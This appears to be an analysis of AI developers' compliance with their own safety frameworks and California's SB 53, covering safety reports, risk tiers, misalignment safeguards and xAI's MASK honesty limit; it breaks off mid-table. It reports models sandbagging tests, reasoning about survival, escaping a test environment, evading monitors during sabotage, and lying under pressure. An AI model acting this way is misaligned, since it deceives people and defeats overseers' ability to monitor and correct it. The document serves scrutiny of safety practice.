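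The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, asked Google why. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the exchange. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and Gemini 3 Pro had scored only 31.1 percent on the same puzzles. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluation of that model still applied. Google DeepMind had published that evaluation in November as *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests and that they supported releasing the upgrade.

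On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. Gallagher concludes that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

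The puzzle scores support Gallagher's reading. Comparing 84.6 with 31.1 percent is a little unfair, because only one of the models was in Deep Think mode. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) gives a better baseline of 45.1 percent for the December version, although that version could also run code.

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Without Deep Think | With Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
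| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

Deep Think added 14 points to the older model's score and 7.5 to the newer one's. Switching to the newer model added 46 points without Deep Think and 39.5 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the newer model, the part of the upgrade that Google had not announced.

A high score on logic puzzles is a good reason to test a model again, though it does not show that the model is dangerous. Google's framework allows some reliance on old results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that the company sets an alert threshold some way below each critical capability level, the point at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical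 level. It also tests whenever it detects a significant jump in capability.

This reasoning did not apply to cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for them, so by Google's own logic the November result could not show that a stronger model was still below the critical level. Google needed new cyberattack tests, and until 19 February the only public evidence that it had run any was a spokesperson's statement.

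The results in the card were mostly reassuring. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think mode and found that it had not reached any critical level. The model was more capable of cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. Accounting for the cost of the extra computation, it performed considerably worse on cyberattacks with Deep Think than without it. It was no better than its predecessor at persuading people to change their beliefs.

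Other results showed larger gains. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance. In one task the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google judged its performance on the other tests too inconsistent to reach the alert threshold. All of these results were relevant to anyone deciding on 12 February whether to rely on the November report.

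Under SB 53, Google deployed the upgrade on 12 February. Paying subscribers are third parties who were using the model for their own purposes, so it doesn't matter whether the invited researchers and businesses count as evaluators. It is uncertain whether Google had deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google would struggle to deny it, since it gave that model a new name, its own card and a full evaluation a week later. The report would then have been seven days late. Google could reply that the card describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", which would make it a modification, and that Google's own framework determines which modifications are substantial. The promise to evaluate material increases in performance would weaken that reply. SB 53 has no grace period, although the EU's code sometimes allows a delay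 of up to 15 days.

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the update clarifies when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model. This should make a similar dispute easier to settle, although Google still writes the criterion.

### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models to people who want the best possible performance on hard tasks. These versions are slower and much more expensive than the ordinary ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. On the day it released GPT-5.4 Pro, it also published the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers the ordinary reasoning version but not Pro.

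*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) argues that OpenAI has twice released the best model in the world for some risky tasks without a public safety evaluation ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). The two outside researchers discovered the gap when they accidentally ran LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, spending $6,000. The scores were much higher than they expected, and when they looked for official results for comparison, they found no safety-relevant results for Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 83.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, against 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it also led on a test of finding information online.

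They soon added a prominent correction. Readers had pointed out that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation, and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, when others had already criticized it. The two researchers accepted both points and said they should have looked harder into what Pro was. They had also thought from the start that GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters block dangerous requests.

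OpenAI had said when it released o3-pro that the o3 card contained the full safety details, because both used the same underlying model. One reader of the post suggested a fuller version of the argument. Anyone can question the ordinary model many times and have a model choose the best answer, so tests of the ordinary model should already allow for this. If the ordinary model is safe even when used this way, Pro should be safe too.

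The argument depends on how hard the testers tried to get the ordinary model's best performance. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83 percent. The system still has to pick out the right answer, so its success rate would be lower than that, but it could be far above 20 percent. A test that allows one attempt could put the ordinary model below a risk threshold that the Pro version would cross.

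OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the Pro version as the Thinking model with "parallel test time compute", meaning that it does more work at once while answering. The company tested this version separately on biology because the extra computation can raise scores and the ordinary model was already near the threshold for high capability. Mahajan and the co-author could not find out whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, even internally. They argued that tests should measure the whole system that customers can buy, and noted that OpenAI lists Pro as a separate model at a much higher price.

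SB 53 did not apply to GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out three weeks before the act took effect. It did apply to GPT-5.4 Pro in March, which OpenAI clearly deployed by selling it to customers. But the act requires a report only for a new or substantially modified *model*. If Pro is the Thinking model unchanged, with extra computation only when it answers, OpenAI could reasonably say that Pro is neither new nor modified and that the Thinking card, published the same day, was the required report. That argument would fail if Pro had received further training, or if OpenAI's own criterion for a substantial modification included changes of this kind.

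OpenAI had been more willing to report on a version that it trained separately. In May 2025, it put a version of o3 into Operator, a product that uses a web browser on a customer's behalf, and published an addendum to the o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025).

Google's first answer about Deep Think relied on the same reasoning as OpenAI's answer about o3-pro, that a mode that adds computation does not need a new report if the underlying model already has one. This reasoning is defensible when the underlying model is the same, but outsiders usually can't check whether it is, and in Google's case the model had apparently changed.

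OpenAI has since explained its practice more openly. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with parallel computation. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. The GPT-5.4 card included no such explanation. OpenAI still decides when Pro needs its own test, but critics can now ask why it did or did not run one in a particular area.

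### Release and report dates

The table gives release and report dates for eight launches. Most of the dates come from the developers' own cards and announcements. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from PauseAI's timeline, and those for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini come from press reports. The release date of Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a listing on Google's cloud service that TechInformed reported.

| Model | Public release | First report covering it | Gap | SB 53 in force |
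|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | No card | No |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Same day | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Same month | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | 7 days | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | Same day | Yes |
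| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | Same day | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Same day | Yes |

The gap between release and safety report has narrowed for the companies' main models. Google took three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but published one for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the day of release. It is less clear that SB 53 caused the change, because OpenAI was already publishing on the day of release in April 2025, and Google published its Gemini 3 Pro card the same month it released the model, before the act took effect. Eight launches are also too few to measure a trend across the industry, and several were included because people complained about them.

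The disputes of 2026 were about versions of a model. Google upgraded a mode before reporting on the underlying model, and OpenAI sold a Pro version that its card did not cover. Versions have since become easier to find in OpenAI's reports. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, a relative of GPT-6 Astra, and documents for the October 2026 updates of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

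A safety report published on release day can still give outsiders a little time to check it if the developer releases the model in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Most customers therefore got the model shortly after its safety report came out.

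A report written for release day may also need correcting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated list of changes, though SB 53 does not require one. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and removed a chart it considered confusing. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had originally set up the test incorrectly.

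## Companies with two safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two safety frameworks. One describes how the company wants to handle severe risks. The other is meant to satisfy SB 53 and similar rules elsewhere, and the company must follow it in California. A developer can report a model's results under either framework, and the choice affects what readers learn. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest rating for cyberattacks under the company's own framework. The legal framework also has a scale for loss of control, but OpenAI has apparently not published Astra's rating on it.

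Even a single framework can leave room for argument, as OpenAI discovered in February 2026, before it published its second.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

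OpenAI screens for High cybersecurity capability with three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on known flaws in web applications, and break-ins to simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 80 percent of the simulated break-ins at least once in 16 tries, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability.

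The framework's table of requirements for each rating covers models with High cybersecurity capability. Whenever OpenAI puts such a model into "large-scale internal deployment", it must have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which Appendix C.2 of the framework describes. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI's own use of the model creates the danger here, because a model that is skilled at hacking and runs throughout the company might be able to switch off the systems that monitor it.

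According to the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column does not include this condition. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project applied the safeguards column as written. It argued that the model needed the misalignment safeguards because OpenAI had rated it High, and that it did not appear to have them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected this interpretation. The company said that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked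 this autonomy.

OpenAI had already given this explanation in the system card. A note near the end, in a section on internal deployment, says the company had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. But the introduction says OpenAI was treating the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction would reasonably assume all the safeguards in the table were in place.

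OpenAI deserves some credit for being the one to disclose the problem. But the note came out on the day of the release, so outsiders had no chance to challenge the interpretation before OpenAI relied on it. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

Several critics denied that it was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

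However, one outside reader had found the passage confusing ten months earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review written when the framework came out in April 2025, said that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The reviewer called OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety and had no obvious reason to help it. The review makes OpenAI's claim of ambiguity more believable, but the company also had ten months to fix the wording.

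Other parts of the framework support each side:

- **For OpenAI:** The framework lists long-range autonomy among the risks that need more research. One possible response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model also has High capability in any category. For cybersecurity, that response would be redundant if a High rating already required the safeguards on its own.
- **For the Midas Project:** Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, lists five ways to show that a model meets the misalignment standard. One is to show through tests that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. If models without long-range autonomy were exempt from the standard, there would be little reason to list this as a way of meeting it.

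The appendix suggests a compromise between the two interpretations, in which the standard applied to GPT-5.3-Codex but OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

OpenAI would have found that hard to demonstrate. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on rough substitutes, such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that these substitutes had shown no long-range autonomy, and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

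The card contains evidence for both views. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI thought the simulated break-ins suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the scenarios when the security company Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks.

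OpenAI couldn't rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it. It also lacked the tests to rule out long-range autonomy, but assumed the model did not have it. If it had been equally cautious about both, its own interpretation of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and it thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to be misaligned. But the monitoring system reviewed the model's actions only after they happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework requires.

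Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also tested the model and found that it rarely deceived people covertly but sometimes underperformed on purpose in biology and chemistry tests, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". In Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It was following instructions to commit sabotage, so the score doesn't measure its willingness to do so.

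The Midas Project is therefore probably right that OpenAI lacked the full safeguards. It is less clearly right that the framework required them.

The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Some experts doubted that the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

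OpenAI had stronger protections for GPT-6 Astra in September. It monitored all internal work in which Astra used tools, with alerts sent to people who could stop a job. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. OpenAI wrote in Astra's card that the Preparedness Framework required internal safeguards "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". As in February, the company treated autonomy as part of the reason for the safeguards.

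### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The new document identifies itself as the framework that SB 53 requires. It also serves as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI needs under the EU's code of practice.

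The two documents overlap, but they do not cover the same dangers or define severe harm in the same way.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
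| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, with no levels | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons, but still under research |
| AI that improves itself | High and Critical | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | No category of its own | Tiers 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | A category with no tiers |
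| Consequence of a higher level | Specific safeguards, or a halt to development | "Appropriate" safeguards |

Readers can sometimes work out a rating under one framework from the rating under the other. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 is defined nearly the same way as High, and Tier 3 nearly the same way as Critical. Readers cannot convert ratings for loss of control or manipulation this way.

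In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by omitting tiers and so departing from its own framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI did not assign a tier in any of the four categories in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the law. These statements do not explain why OpenAI left out the tiers.

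The safety overview at the start of Astra's card is consistent with the complaint. It rates the model Critical for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework and does not mention tiers. But Nolan and Forlini go too far when they write that the cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories. Astra's card discusses cyberattacks and whether the model stays within its limits at length, although it does not organize the results under the new framework's headings.

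How much the omission matters depends on the category:

- **Cyberattacks.** Astra's Critical rating tells readers that it would be in Tier 3, so they lose little.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The framework has no tiers for manipulation, so OpenAI could not have assigned one. The company says that it is still developing a way to assess this risk, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.
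- **Loss of control.** This is the most important omission, because the framework does define tiers here and the older framework has no equivalent.

Astra's results show why a loss-of-control tier would be useful. Tier 2 requires a model to perform roughly as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and to reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests, including some that monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found that Astra was generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions without being told to.

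Evading monitors "sometimes" may not count as evading them reliably, so Astra could be in Tier 1 or Tier 2. OpenAI reported the evidence but not its conclusion. Outside readers can see that monitoring Astra has become harder but cannot tell whether the company thinks the model has reached a new level of risk.

The different definitions of severe harm also affect the ratings that OpenAI does publish. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company concluded that its cyber safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk under the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be far below that level but five times the threshold in SB 53. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also protect against many smaller harms, so they may well reduce the risk of a $5 billion attack, but the published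 conclusion doesn't directly address that risk.

The framework does not clearly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but it also wrote, without that qualification, that when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It wrote that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and publishes details in system cards. If its assessment of Astra included a tier for loss of control, it is hard to see why a public summary of the results would omit the tier.

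A published tier would have committed OpenAI to little. Nolan and Forlini write that the company promised different safeguards for each tier, but the framework's tables contain only descriptions and examples. In a separate section, OpenAI says it will use "appropriate" safeguards and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The Preparedness Framework is more specific. For example, it requires OpenAI to stop developing a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

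### Anthropic's two frameworks

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company said the voluntary policy would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it.

There is a sensible argument for keeping a separate voluntary policy. If a company could face penalties for breaking any promise in its framework, it might promise only what it was certain to deliver. A voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals and change them as it learns.

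According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It sorts models into risk tiers, explains Anthropic's approach to safeguards, and describes how the company protects its models from theft and responds to safety incidents. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it attaches no binding safeguards to the tiers. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can explain its approach to safeguards without committing to any particular one.

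Anthropic's voluntary policy used to be much stricter. It set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organization.

Suppose that in January 2026 Anthropic had found that a new model was about to reach a dangerous level and that the necessary safeguards weren't ready. The voluntary policy would have called for a pause, but California could have enforced only the compliance framework. Under that framework, as Gallagher describes it, the model would have moved into a higher tier, but Anthropic wouldn't have had to add any specific safeguard.

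On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, and regular Risk Reports with provisions for outside review.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found the capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. MarketNews's summary of the announcement adds that regulation had moved slowly and that a single company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

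In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as a reason that it had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the capabilities in question. If a test result could force a company to stop work while its rivals continued, it would have a strong motive to conclude that its model was below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

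The pressure could affect any company that sets itself strict rules and also judges whether it has met them. Weaker rules reduce the temptation to interpret results generously, but they also make the results matter less. Another solution is to keep the rules strict and have somebody else judge the results. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of updates).

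Critics objected both to the new policy and to the way Anthropic had abandoned the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

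When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it said that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its best-known commitment. SB 53 did not apply to the change because the commitment was in the voluntary policy.

Making the voluntary policy Anthropic's legal framework would have changed less than this suggests. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, so Anthropic could still have removed the promise to pause, and it published its reasons anyway. The main difference is that the promise would have legally bound Anthropic until it changed the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows four more revisions by 8 July, so promises in either kind of document may not last long.

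The complaint against Anthropic therefore differs from those against OpenAI. Gallagher objects that Anthropic's compliance framework requires too little, but does not accuse the company of breaking it and thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

### What a court would have to decide

If California's Attorney General sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, the court would first have to decide which document was legally binding in February 2026. OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework. In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the Preparedness Framework but did not deny that SB 53 applied to it. If OpenAI released a similar model today, it could argue that the Preparedness Framework is now voluntary and that breaking it does not break the law.

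The court would then have to interpret the disputed line. If it accepted whatever meaning the company says it intended, a framework would be almost impossible to enforce, because the company could always claim to have meant something narrower. If it always chose the strictest meaning, companies would be encouraged to write less in their frameworks. SB 53 does not specify which approach to take. The court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's internal use of the model was "large-scale", which the framework does not define.

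OpenAI would have a stronger defense if the case were about misleading statements. The Attorney General could argue that the phrase "activating the associated safeguards" gave a false impression, but OpenAI could point to the explanation later in the same card. OpenAI could also rely on the good-faith exemption. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, that exemption applies only to false or misleading statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

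OpenAI's internal records would be central to a case about the missing tiers because they could show whether the company had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. If it had, the court would have to decide whether the public summary should have included that tier. If it hadn't, the court would have to decide whether "where appropriate and practicable" allowed OpenAI not to assign one.

The financial risk to OpenAI is small. If the court treated each of the three cards as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, or about $4 for every $1 million of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites. A ruling could still matter a great deal to other developers, because it would show them how precisely they have to follow their own frameworks.

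California has not said publicly whether it agrees with the Midas Project. In February, a representative of the Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office announced its subpoena to OpenAI in September without linking it to the dispute over misalignment safeguards or to the missing tiers.

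## xAI's honesty threshold for Grok

In August 2025 xAI adopted a limit that outsiders could check. It would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a public honesty test. Six days later xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a coding model and released it anyway. A later Grok model had a rate of 49 percent. The rates for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 are below 2 percent, but xAI now scores the test differently, and its June 2026 safety framework no longer contains the limit.

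### How MASK separates lying from error

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or mistaken. Developers have often presented tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure lying alone. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that someone else will believe it.

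Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. MASK uses a practical substitute, which is the answer a model gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. The test has three steps:

1. The tester gives the model a scenario that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.
2. The tester asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
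3. A second language model works out what each response asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

One of the facts in MASK is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. The responses in this table are invented.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Yes | No |
| 9% each time | 9% | No | No |
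| 11.4% each time | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% each time | Avoids giving a figure | Yes | No |
| A different figure each time | 5% | No clear belief | No |

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies. MASK has 1,500 questions, of which 1,000 are public. The researchers keep the other 500 private to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. xAI uses a set of 1,000.

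*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure that the questions apply. In one, the instructions privately give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others ask it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation.

The automatic marking is fairly reliable. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the test's labels in 83.6 percent of cases. Among the ten models in their published list, dishonesty rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, an older xAI model.

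### The limit and the coding model

The Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August set "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as the criterion for deployment. It set no other numerical limit for loss of control. xAI reasoned that people could find it harder to keep control of a model that tends to deceive.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The criticism has merit because in many MASK scenarios a person wants the model to mislead someone else, so a high dishonesty score may show too much obedience rather than aims of the model's own. A model that hid its real goals from its developer could still do well.

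The limit was also lenient. Only two of the ten models listed by Ren and colleagues, Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3, would have failed it. xAI already had a passing score for its main model. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 43 percent.

The next model still exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI suggested that this was partly because its safety training had taught the model to answer every request that did not show clear criminal intent. It concluded that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns", since the model was for writing software and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

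The card does not mention the 50 percent limit, and the framework contains no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for repeating most of the Grok 4 tests. It is hard to see why that possibility justified running the test but not acting on the result.

Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger with a coding model, because it can act as well as talk. That is a good reason to test a coding model's honesty, but MASK may not be the best test. xAI ran it without the software that lets the model use tools, and its questions have little to do with programming. A more relevant test would check whether a model truthfully reports what it has done to a customer's code. xAI now has such a test, FalseClaimBench, on which Grok 4.5 scored 84 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored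 65 percent.

xAI could therefore have made a reasonable case for holding coding models to a different test. It would have been much more convincing if xAI had put the exception in the framework before it knew the score. SB 53 was still four months from taking effect, so xAI broke its own rule but not the law.

### Grok 4.1 and the margin of error

In November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1 in two versions, one that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly. Gallagher writes that the reasoning version, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an honesty rate of 49 percent, but The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* calls the same figure a deception rate.

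The Decoder is right that xAI reported dishonesty rather than honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists dishonesty rates of 0.49 for Grok 4.1 Thinking and 0.46 for the other version. If 49 percent were the honesty score, the dishonesty rate would be 51 percent and xAI would have exceeded its limit. The two measures are easy to confuse because the card's text explains how to calculate an honesty score, but its table reports dishonesty.

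xAI tested both versions with the system prompt it used in its products, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. It wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had lowered the rate at which it lied. But both versions lied more often than Grok 4 had. The two statements are compatible if Grok 4.1 would have been worse still without the training, but the card gives no figure for that.

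A score of 49 percent is below 50, but 1,000 questions are too few to show that the model would lie less than half the time on questions of this kind. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either side of the score, from 45.9 to 52.1 percent. A model that would lie on exactly half the questions in the pool would score 49 percent or lower about 27 percent of the time. To distinguish 49 from 50 with the usual confidence, xAI would need about 9,600 questions. Mistakes in the automatic marking add further uncertainty.

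xAI could fairly reply that its rule concerned the score on MASK itself, not on a larger pool of imaginary questions, and that 49 is less than 50. By the wording of the rule, Grok 4.1 Thinking passed. But the pass is weak evidence that it was more honest than a model that narrowly failed.

The table applies two other possible rules to the same scores. The figure for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, comes from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The intervals assume 1,000 questions.

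| Model | Dishonesty rate | 95% interval | Below 50% | Whole interval below 50% | Below 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
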